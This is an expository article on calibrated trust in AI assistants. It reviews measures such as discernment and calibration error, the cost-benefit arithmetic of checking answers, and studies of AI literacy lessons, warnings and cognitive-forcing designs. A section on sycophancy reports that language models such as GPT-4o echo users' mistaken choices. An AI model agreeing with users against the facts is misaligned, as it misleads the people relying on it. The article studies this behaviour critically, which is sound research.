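# Who should carry the burden of calibrated trust, the user or the model

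## What calibrated trust means and how it is measured

Calibrated trust is trust that rises and falls with how likely a system is to be right. Researchers first studied it in pilots, ships' crews and factory operators who worked with automatic controls, and it now concerns anyone who asks an AI assistant a question. Most of these assistants run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce more of it. They answer almost any question fluently, and their wrong answers usually read as smoothly as their right ones. Users should accept the right answers and reject the wrong ones, but they usually cannot tell them apart. One remedy is to train or prompt users to judge better. The other is to change the model so that it states how unsure it is, declines to answer when it is too unsure (abstention) or shows its sources.

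People left to judge for themselves when to trust a model can do it very badly. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could get advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers had picked questions that this model nearly always got wrong. In one of the experiments, people without the model declined to answer 44% of the questions, and people with it declined 3%. Where no money was at stake, access to the model cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that asked people how confident they were, the average was 29.6 out of 100 without the model and 75.9 with it. People with the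 model answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up an answer they knew or could have reached.

Three of the experiments tested whether money would help. Participants in the paid groups earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. When the researchers explained this only at the start, paid participants with the model declined hardly more often than unpaid ones (2% of questions against 1%), although they asked for advice less and got 17% right instead of 10%. A reminder beside every question raised the rate of declining from 2% to 8%, far below the 41% among people who had the same money at stake and no model. The last experiment displayed the model's answer automatically, as search engines now often do, and the results were much the same. None of the five experiments tested warning participants that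 the advice might be wrong or teaching them where such models fail.

These experiments deliberately gave people bad advice, which limits what they can show. The researchers also tried three newer models, which all failed on the hardest question but often answered the others correctly. Someone who accepts every answer from a very accurate model will be right nearly every time in ordinary use, but would have looked helpless in these experiments. A test of calibrated trust has to include both right and wrong advice.

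### Trust, reliance and two kinds of calibration

Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004), which much later work builds on, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Users trust an AI system to the extent that they expect its answers to be right, and they rely on it when they accept an answer or act on it. The two usually go together, but an operator may trust a machine and have no time to switch it on, and an office worker with a deadline may paste in a summary they only half believe. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, argue that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot replace a record of what people did. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI advice in the right cases, and point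 out that users can report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

Lee and See call trust calibrated when its level matches the system's capability. As an example of overtrust, they give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Operators in some paper mills trusted too little and rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them. Lee and See add that trust should also have resolution, so that large differences in capability produce large differences in trust, and specificity, so that it attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole. Both are especially important with AI assistants, because a user may know that an assistant is right nine times in ten and still trust the wrong answer as much as the nine right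 ones.

A model's own confidence is calibrated when its stated probabilities match its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers to which it gives a 70% probability are right. A common measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Good calibration helps users only if the model's confidence estimates reach them. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports expected calibration error for several models' own confidence and for the confidence of people who had read those models' answers and explanations. The people's error was much larger, and on multiple-choice questions this was mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy.

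Calibrated confidence isn't enough, even when it reaches users. Suppose a model is right on 75% of questions and attaches "75%" to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users find the 25% of answers that are wrong. For that, its confidence has to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls this property discrimination and distinguishes it from calibration. Users also need to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones, and researchers can observe this ability in which answers they accept and reject.

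### The four cases

Advice is right or wrong, and the user follows it or does not.

| | User follows the advice | User does not follow it |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Underreliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Correct rejection |

The idea goes back to Lee and See, who connected overtrust with the misuse of machines and distrust with their disuse, two terms they took from earlier work by Parasuraman and Riley. Schoeffer and colleagues set out the four cases for AI advice on yes-or-no decisions. There, following right advice and rejecting wrong advice both lead to a right decision. (With more than two options, a user can reject a wrong answer and replace it with another wrong one.)

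The simplest statistic, how often people agree with the AI, doesn't show whether they followed its right recommendations or its wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues give the example of a system that is right in 7 decisions out of 10. A person who always follows it gets 70% of the decisions right, and a person who always overrides it gets 30% right. Someone who follows it 7 times has a 70% agreement rate, but their accuracy depends on which recommendations they follow. If they follow the 7 right ones and override the 3 wrong ones, they get 100% right. If they follow all 3 wrong ones and only 4 of the right ones, they get 40% right.

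The four-way table has a weakness too, because it counts users as following the advice even when they would have given the same answer without it. To address this, participants in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answer. Researchers can set aside the cases where the first answer matched the advice and measure how often people gave up a wrong answer for right advice, and how often they kept a right answer despite wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues introduced this pair of rates in 2023, and about half of the reviewed studies use it. The method is somewhat unrealistic, since people outside the laboratory seldom commit to an answer before they see the machine's, and those who have committed may be reluctant to change it.

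### Discernment

Discernment is the rate at which a user follows right advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Someone who accepts everything follows 100% of both, so their discernment is zero. It is also zero for someone who rejects everything or flips a coin. Only a user who follows all the right advice and none of the wrong reaches the maximum of 100 percentage points.

People do poorly by this measure. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on tasks ranging from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time. When right advice contradicted their first answer, people switched to it in 34% of cases. When wrong advice contradicted a right first answer, they switched in 20%, so discernment on the disputed cases was 14 points. The paper uses signal detection theory,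 a method from psychology that separates a person's general readiness to say yes from their ability to tell one kind of case from another. People in these datasets were too attached to their first answers, whereas participants in the film experiments gave theirs up too easily. Correcting either habit changes how much people rely on AI, but not necessarily whether they rely on it when it is right.

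An experiment on used-car prices shows how easily the two can be confused. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. Participants got advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model that can also read images, and the researchers chose the cars so that the model was right 75% of the time. In the simplest condition, C1, people saw only the model's overall verdict. In the most detailed, C4, they saw three verdicts, each with an explanation: one overall, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the written specifications.

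| | C1: overall verdict only | C4: three verdicts, each explained |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Discernment | 11.6 points | 12.8 points |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

With the richer display in C4, people mostly followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. The display was a success when judged by correct decisions, but discernment rose by only 1.2 points, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance with 60 people in each condition.

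A little algebra shows where the extra correct decisions came from. Write *a* for the share of advice that is right, *F* for the share that people follow and *D* for discernment. On a yes-or-no decision,

accuracy = (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*F* + 2*a*(1 − *a*)*D*.

If the AI is right more than half the time, the middle term grows with *F*, so accuracy rises whenever people follow more of its advice, even if they get no better at spotting errors. Between C1 and C4, the share of advice people followed rose from 64.9% to 74.1%. With discernment held at 11.6 points, that increase alone would have raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.4%, nearly the whole gain. If the AI had been wrong more often than right, the same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy.

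The 74.1% can also mislead as a measure of whether trust matches capability. People followed almost two thirds of the system's wrong advice, even though the overall share they followed was close to its 75% accuracy. Following all the advice would have given 75% correct decisions, a higher share than any group in the experiment achieved. Across all conditions, participants overrode right advice about twice as often as wrong advice.

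Mishra and colleagues also found that people took agreement between the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications as confirmation, even though the AI was right equally often whether or not the two agreed. When the verdicts agreed, people who saw them followed right advice more often (80.0%, up from 70.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%), so discernment fell from 8.3 points to 5. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. The participants were ordinary car buyers and got no feedback on their decisions, so they had no chance to learn that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right.

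The two faults need different remedies, so it helps to measure them separately. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares a real user with an ideal one who follows the AI equally often but in the best cases. The difference in their performance is the loss from poor discrimination. Any further gain the ideal user could make by following the AI more often or less often is the loss from the wrong amount of reliance. Encouraging people to trust AI more, or to trust it less, can reduce only the second loss.

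### When checking pays

A user who cannot judge an answer by looking at it can check it against a source. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of an error times the loss it would cause exceeds the effort of the check. For example, if a check takes 2 minutes and catches every error, and the user loses 60 minutes to each uncaught error, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2/60, or about 3.3%.

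Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and an uncaught error loses 60. If a model is right 95% of the time, never checking loses an average of 0.05 × 60 = 3 minutes per answer, so checking every answer is better. Now suppose the model marks 80% of its answers as safe and 20% as doubtful, and that the safe answers are 99% right and the doubtful ones 79% right. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. The expected loss from an unchecked answer is 0.6 minutes in the safe group, which is less than the 2 minutes a check takes, and 12.6 minutes in the doubtful group, so the user saves time by checking only the doubtful group.

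| Policy | Minutes spent checking, per answer | Minutes lost to errors, per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Always check | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Check a random 20% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 2.80 |
| Check the doubtful 20% | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.88 |

The marks cut the cost by more than half compared with checking everything, without making the model more accurate. The random row shows that this reduction depends on marking the right answers. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which looks at AI in regulated firms, recommends on similar grounds that buyers ask a vendor whether a system can tell when it is wrong, as well as how accurate it is.

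The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The marks in the example score about 0.84, which is near the top of what researchers have measured. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* collects results from several methods and models on realistic factual questions, and most lie between 0.70 and 0.85. Experiments could test how far training can improve a model's marks and how much even calibrated confidence can help a user.

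Real checks also miss errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a check as a search that is more likely to find an error the longer it lasts, and includes the time that repairs take. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 to repair, but loses 600 minutes if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile once the model is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. A worker who believes the model errs ten times less often than it does saves about 12 minutes on each task at first, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the errors that got through. Underestimating the model by the same factor loses only 7 minutes. (These figures hold for a model bad enough that even the overtrusting worker does some checking.) This difference is a reason to err towards suspicion when missed errors do a lot of damage. However, the analysis assumes an optimal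 worker, and Lijo's only experimental test of it used AI reviewers, not people.

The rule for checking depends on the chance that an answer is wrong, the time lost if it is, and the time a check takes, and no one party has all three numbers. In the example with the 2-minute check, suppose an error loses the user 600 minutes instead of 60. Even an answer from the safe group then carries an expected loss of 6 minutes, so the user should check everything. If an error loses only 5 minutes, even the doubtful answers are not worth checking. The marks are the same in each case, but the loss depends on how the answer is used, such as whether a figure goes into a private note or a company's accounts. The user knows this, but the model doesn't have that information unless someone provides it. The user also knows how long a check would take and sometimes has facts that the model never had. The user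 usually doesn't know the chance that this particular answer is wrong, which the model may be able to supply.

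## Teaching users when to trust a model

A lesson on AI can teach people how often models are wrong, what kinds of mistakes they tend to make and how to check an answer. Researchers call this knowledge AI literacy. But a lesson cannot show people whether the answer in front of them is wrong.

Knowing that a model is right 90% of the time doesn't help a user decide which answers to reject. Knowing its typical mistakes is more useful, because the user can then separate safer answers from riskier ones. If the model is right on 98% of questions about well-known facts and 82% of questions about obscure ones, a user who asks equally many of each can find nine tenths of the errors by checking only the answers about obscure facts. But 82% of those answers are still right, and the user has to know the subject or check each one to find the 18% that are wrong.

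Many users already know that language models hallucinate, or present false statements as fact. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 82% of participants were familiar with hallucinations, and 68% said they had encountered them. Of those who had, 58% said they recognised hallucinations mainly by the poor quality of the content. People who rely on that sign will miss false answers that look good, and telling them again that hallucinations exist is unlikely to change this.

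### Short texts

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested whether a few minutes of reading about ChatGPT would make students less likely to accept its wrong answers. They gave 36 Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Half of the solutions were wrong. Before starting, 17 students read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. The other 19 read the same introduction followed by an explanation of how ChatGPT works, examples of its mistakes and advice on using it. The longer text took them 4.3 minutes on average.

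Across both groups, students followed the wrong solutions 52.1% of the time.

| | Introduction only | Introduction and literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right solutions | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Followed wrong solutions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Discernment | 25.0 points | 14.5 points |

Students who read the literacy text followed ChatGPT less, by 17.7 points when its solutions were right and 7.2 points when they were wrong. Only the difference for right solutions was statistically significant.

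With so few students, the result for wrong solutions is weak evidence of whether such texts work. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13, so the text could have cut overreliance by almost half or increased it by almost a quarter. An experiment would need about 500 students to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect as small as 7 points. Puppart and Aru suggest that a larger study would probably not find a large effect either, but their data can't establish that. Their estimate for right solutions is also imprecise, with an interval from 2 to 33 points.

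In *Gümnaasiumiõpilaste liigne tuginemine ChatGPT valedele soovitustele*, the thesis on the same 36 students, Puppart (2025) explains that the wrong solutions contained errors a careful reader should notice even without being able to solve the puzzle. In one, ChatGPT concluded that an object weighed minus 200 grams. But the literacy text didn't make students read more slowly. They took an average of 1.56 minutes to decide whether to use a solution, compared with 1.64 minutes in the other group. Students who took longer over the wrong solutions rejected more of them, but those who took longer over the right solutions also rejected more of those, so slower reading might not have been enough.

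Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which a text reduced overreliance by warning people that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data. Readers could use that warning to decide when to be suspicious, whereas a general account of ChatGPT's faults applies equally to every puzzle. This may explain the better result, but the two experiments also used different systems, tasks and participants. Puppart and Aru also cite Morrill and Noetel (2023), whose five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance, so a short text can do more than make people suspicious.

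### Practice

Longer courses let people try out what they learn. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues tested a two-hour workshop with pupils aged 13 to 15 at a French school (*Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, 2026). The pupils learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. They then practised in small groups by predicting whether a prompt would get a good answer, trying it, judging the answer and revising the prompt if necessary.

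Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 of whom had attended the workshop, worked on six science problems with a chatbot, in most cases GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. The pupils were not told that half of these prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, and the others accepted 66.7%. After accepting an incomplete prompt, pupils from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. Pupils from the workshop were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final answers scored an average of 11.4 out of 20, about one point more than the other group's.

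Pupils who took the workshop accepted 74.4% of the complete prompts, close to the 79.2% in the other group, so the workshop didn't simply make them reject more of everything. They accepted complete prompts 22.9 points more often than incomplete ones, compared with 12.5 points without the workshop, although the difference between these gaps could be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils to act when they noticed a problem, by rewriting the prompt or asking another question. The practice sessions had rehearsed these steps on other subjects.

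The school assigned whole classes to each group by timetable because it could not assign pupils individually. Some classes may already have been better at science, which could account for part of the difference in scores. Twenty-seven pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The test did not cover checking facts against other sources, and it came too soon after the workshop to show whether the habits last.

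Pupils' responses to a questionnaire about their own knowledge had almost no correlation with their scores on the science problems (r = 0.01) and did not predict how they handled the prompts. The questionnaire, which they filled in before the test, asked among other things whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and thought its answers reliable. Nobody had formally validated this version for the age group, but the results from the Estonian students also suggest caution about self-reports. Those who had read the literacy text said they now knew better how to use ChatGPT, although they were no better at telling its right solutions from its wrong ones.

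A tutorial on how models work can also raise people's self-rated knowledge of AI without clearly changing their trust more than other material about AI does. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. Afterwards, they rated their AI literacy higher than a control group did (55.2 points versus 51.4). Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because the control group's material also discussed AI's limitations.

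Some of a model's mistakes start with the user, because language models tend to agree with people even when those people are wrong (sycophancy). In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tried to teach people with little experience of chatbots to counteract this. Their 60 participants ranked options in imagined survival situations, first alone and then after a conversation with GPT-4o. People who started with worse rankings, and so most needed correction, got worse advice.

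After two such tasks, all participants watched a video about AI that mentioned sycophancy. Then 28 received general tips on writing prompts, and 32 learned to look out for agreement, leave their own assumptions out of their prompts and ask the model for criticism and evidence. In the next two tasks, the odds that GPT-4o would repeat the second group's wrong choices at exactly the same rank fell by about three quarters relative to the first group. But it still included as many of their wrong choices in its advice, and their final rankings were no more accurate. Even the improvement in ranks is uncertain, because GPT-4o had matched this group's mistakes more closely before the training, and some of that difference would probably have disappeared without it.

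### Warnings

A warning is quicker than a course and can appear just before a person uses the model. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning in two experiments with a total of 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed a political issue with a language model instructed to change their views. Some first read that such models can sound confident but be wrong, and that people can prompt them to persuade or to present one side of an issue.

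The warning reduced the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). Because the change was small to begin with, this reduction was only about 2 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over both experiments. In the second experiment, some participants also learned which side the model would argue for, but this worked no better than the general warning.

Neither experiment can show whether people resisted false claims more than true ones. The topics were matters of opinion, such as whether to build denser housing or raise the minimum wage, and the researchers did not compare responses to true and false arguments. The result would have been the same if people had become half as responsive to every argument, sound or unsound. Orchinik and Rand point out that the warning did not significantly lower people's trust in AI in general (the estimated fall was 0.8 points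 out of 100). This suggests that people became wary of persuasion but not of AI as a whole. But people who are wary of persuasion can still reject a good argument, and Orchinik and Rand leave to future research whether warnings make people more discerning or only more sceptical.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), 419 people rated the accuracy of genuine answers from a language model and of answers with minor or major hallucinations. A warning about hallucinations lowered the ratings of both kinds of false answer but did not significantly change those of genuine ones. Better discernment would produce this pattern, but a significant change in one case and a non-significant change in the other don't prove that the two changes differ. Participants also only had to rate the answers, which is easier than giving up an answer they need for their work.

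### Doctors and the value of expertise

Professionals have more reason than students or survey participants to take a lesson seriously, and they know the subject. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The training covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors got the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three cases.

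Doctors who got the original recommendations averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who got the altered ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones. About 70% of the doctors in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

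The trial, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, shows that doctors are still vulnerable to wrong advice after 20 hours of AI training. All 44 doctors had taken the course, and Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that a trial without untrained doctors cannot measure what the training did. Untrained doctors might have lost 14 points as well, or 30, so the result does not prove that AI training doesn't work. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial, which tested whether a behavioural nudge could reduce automation bias in 72 AI-trained doctors. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

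Trained doctors can also gain a great deal from a model. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, doctors with a language model scored 27.5 points higher than those with only conventional resources. But in a trial by Goh and colleagues (2024) that Sánchez describes, GPT-4 made almost no difference to 50 doctors, who scored 76% with it and 74% without. Training may explain part of the difference between the trials, but the doctors without a model averaged only 42.6% in the Pakistani trial, which left far more room for improvement. Trained doctors who simply followed the model often would also gain a lot from right advice and lose a lot from wrong advice, so neither Pakistani trial shows whether training helped them to follow it in the right cases.

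A study of medical students raises the same doubt. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then had them rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Rankings improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They apparently noticed that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Every student attended the lecture, so this study can't show the lecture's effect either.

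In these studies, knowing the subject protects people better than anything else, but only partly. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system but that the researchers had written. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
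|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still got over half of those mammograms wrong. Wrong suggestions were far more common than in clinical use, and the ratings had no consequences for patients, so these figures don't show how often radiologists are misled at work.

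The difficulty may have more to do with advice than with AI. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which researchers gave doctors the same wrong advice, attributing it to an AI system in some cases and to a human expert in others. The advice reduced the doctors' accuracy by a similar amount either way. Lessons about how language models work don't address this tendency to follow wrong advice. An experienced radiologist can look at the image and judge it independently, but people usually turn to an AI assistant for things they don't know, and in those cases they lack this protection.

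### Why one lesson can help some people and harm others

Some people give up their own answers too easily, like the participants in the film experiments, and others hold on to theirs too firmly. A lesson that makes everyone more suspicious of AI could help the first group but hurt the second.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, looked for such differences in an experiment with 249 people. Participants answered logic questions, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answers. The advice was right on four of the six questions in each round. After the first round, participants estimated how many questions they had got right. Some then did a four-question tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained any mistakes. Everyone then did a second round.

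The tutorial made people's estimates of their own performance more accurate. Its apparent effect on their use of the advice depended on whether they had overrated or underrated themselves in the first round.

| | Overrated themselves: before and after | Underrated themselves: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 46% → 51% | 73% → 55% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed from theirs | 31% → 36% | 47% → 48% |
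| Gave up a wrong answer for right advice | 24% → 36% | 68% → 45% |
| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 29% → 52% | 72% → 30% |

People who had overrated themselves seemed to use the advice better after the tutorial, although the gains did not meet the researchers' strict standard of significance. People who had underrated themselves did significantly worse. They switched to the AI's answers just as often as before, but in the wrong cases. He and colleagues suggest that these participants came to feel superior to the AI when they learned they were better than they had thought, but that should have made them switch less often.

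Chance could also explain this pattern. In a round of six questions, people who score below their usual level through bad luck are more likely to have overestimated their result, while those who score above it through good luck are more likely to have underestimated it. Both groups tend to return to their usual level in the next round, so the overestimators would appear to improve and the underestimators to get worse even if the tutorial had no effect. In the second round the two groups scored 51% and 55%, close to each other and to the 57% average for all participants over both rounds. Second-round performance did not differ significantly between everyone who had done the tutorial and everyone who had not. This before-and-after comparison is therefore weak evidence that one lesson can help some people and harm others, though the idea is plausible.

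Teachers could avoid part of the problem by first finding out whether a person accepts too much advice or rejects too much. A short test with both right and wrong advice would show this, but a questionnaire about the person's knowledge of AI probably would not.

### Lower trust or better discernment

The table sorts the lessons and warnings by whether they seem to have lowered trust overall or improved discernment.

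| Lesson or warning | Most likely effect | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Literacy text for Estonian students | Lower trust overall | Only 36 students |
| Workshop for French pupils | Better discernment, mainly about prompts | Whole classes assigned by timetable |
| Training against sycophancy | Neither; somewhat less copying of users' mistakes | No gain in final accuracy |
| Warning about political persuasion | Less persuasion; effect on discernment unknown | True and false claims not compared |
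| Warning about hallucinations | Better discernment in accuracy ratings | The two falls in ratings may not differ |
| AI course for doctors | Unknown | No untrained doctors |

Whether lower trust is an improvement depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a lesson makes people 10 percentage points less likely to follow both right and wrong advice. If half the advice is wrong, as in the Estonian experiment, people reject 5 more wrong pieces of advice and 5 more right ones per 100. If the model is right 90% of the time, they reject 1 more wrong one and 9 more right ones. The lesson is then worthwhile only if following a wrong piece of advice does more than 9 times as much damage as rejecting a right one. If the model is right 95% of the time, that threshold rises to 19 times.

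## Making users check before they accept an answer

A user who has learned that chatbots make mistakes still has to remember it in the middle of other work. Designers can instead change how the decision is made, for example by making users wait for the advice or give their own answer before they see it. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing because they interrupt a quick, habitual judgement and make the person think. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

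### Waiting, asking and answering first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which predates ChatGPT, tested three forcing steps on 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary versions, its suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, people had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds for them, or make their own choice first and then revise it if they wished.

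When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people accepted its choice 64% of the time in the ordinary versions and 48% in the forcing versions. They found the right ingredient in 8% of these cases in the ordinary versions and 27% in the forcing versions. People with no AI found it in 49%, so wrong advice made people much less accurate, even in the forcing versions. On the full decision, which included the replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference that could be due to chance.

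Across all meals, people chose the right ingredient 56% of the time in the ordinary versions and 57% in the forcing versions. These averages imply that people also followed less of the right advice with forcing, about 67% instead of 72%. Discernment on this choice therefore rose from about 8 points to 19. Accuracy rose by only one point because right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so rejecting slightly more right advice cancelled most of the gain from rejecting more wrong advice.

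Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy thinking hard with those who enjoy it less. With the forcing steps, acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57% in the first group and from 50% to 37% in the second, though the second drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing steps could widen the gap between such groups, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, both groups found the right ingredient about three times as often with the steps as without them. The people who enjoy thinking hard liked the forcing versions less. When asked whether they would use the system frequently, their average agreement fell from 3.75 to 3.44 out of 5, while the other group's ratings did not change significantly.

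### Why answering first can backfire

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, tested answering first in isolation and found that it increased overreliance. Their 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They saw the grades, family background and tuition debts of 15 students and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. An AI system offered a prediction for every student and was wrong about four. Roughly half the participants had to make their own prediction before they saw the AI's.

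People who answered first had nearly 60% higher odds of accepting a wrong prediction. Their overall agreement with the AI rose less, and that increase could be due to chance, so they probably became worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. Spillner and colleagues suggest that putting effort into their own answer made people more open to the AI's.

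A difference between the two tasks may explain the conflicting results. Each meal contained one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest, and the AI erred by missing it, so people who studied the picture first had a good chance of noticing the mistake. In the other task, no one could tell for certain from a table of grades whether a student would drop out. The answers people gave before seeing the advice were right 67% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing, so many had little reason to prefer their own answer.

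The studies also measure overreliance differently. With only two possible answers, someone who makes a wrong prediction unaided will match the AI whenever it is also wrong, and Spillner and colleagues count this as overreliance. Such matches are much rarer with ten ingredients, so part of the increase may come from people who stuck to their own mistakes. The fall from 64% to 48% in the meal experiment also combines all three forcing steps, which did not differ significantly from one another, so it is weak evidence about answering first in particular.

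Answering first may work better for experts. Spillner and colleagues cite a study by Fogliato and colleagues (2022) in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI system less often if they had first judged the images themselves. Lower agreement doesn't prove better discernment, but radiologists can at least see much of what the AI is judging.

### Hints, highlighting and reminders

Forcing steps can also change how the advice is presented. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared four ways of presenting GPT-4o's answers to about 400 people. Everyone gave their own answer before seeing the advice, so the experiment shows what a change in presentation adds to that step. One task was to answer difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test, with advice that was right half the time. The other was to estimate the number of beans in a jar.

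One group of participants saw plain answers, a second saw the same answers with a reminder to verify them, and a third saw them with red highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. A fourth group got only a hint, which gave the model's reasoning but left them to work out the conclusion. The table covers only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the beans, advice counts as right if it would have improved the person's estimate, and as followed if the person moved more than halfway towards it.

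| What people saw | Logic: followed right advice | Logic: followed wrong advice | Logic: discernment | Beans: discernment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 19 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 21 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 22 points |
| Hint | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 0 points |

On the logic questions, highlighting mostly made people follow less advice of either kind. They also took longer to read the advice and rated it less accurate and less helpful than plain answers. Developers can add highlighting with little extra computation, since the model already calculates word probabilities, but a low probability for a word doesn't necessarily mean the statement containing it is doubtful.

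The hint did better on the logic questions but badly on the beans, where people had to finish a calculation to find out what the model advised. They followed only 45% of the helpful advice, compared with 80% for plain answers, probably because many of them didn't think the calculation was worth doing. The result depends on what counts as following the advice. If any movement towards it counts, the hint raised discernment slightly, from 6 points to 10. Relative to the time they took for their first answer, people with hints still spent almost twice as long on the advice as people with plain answers.

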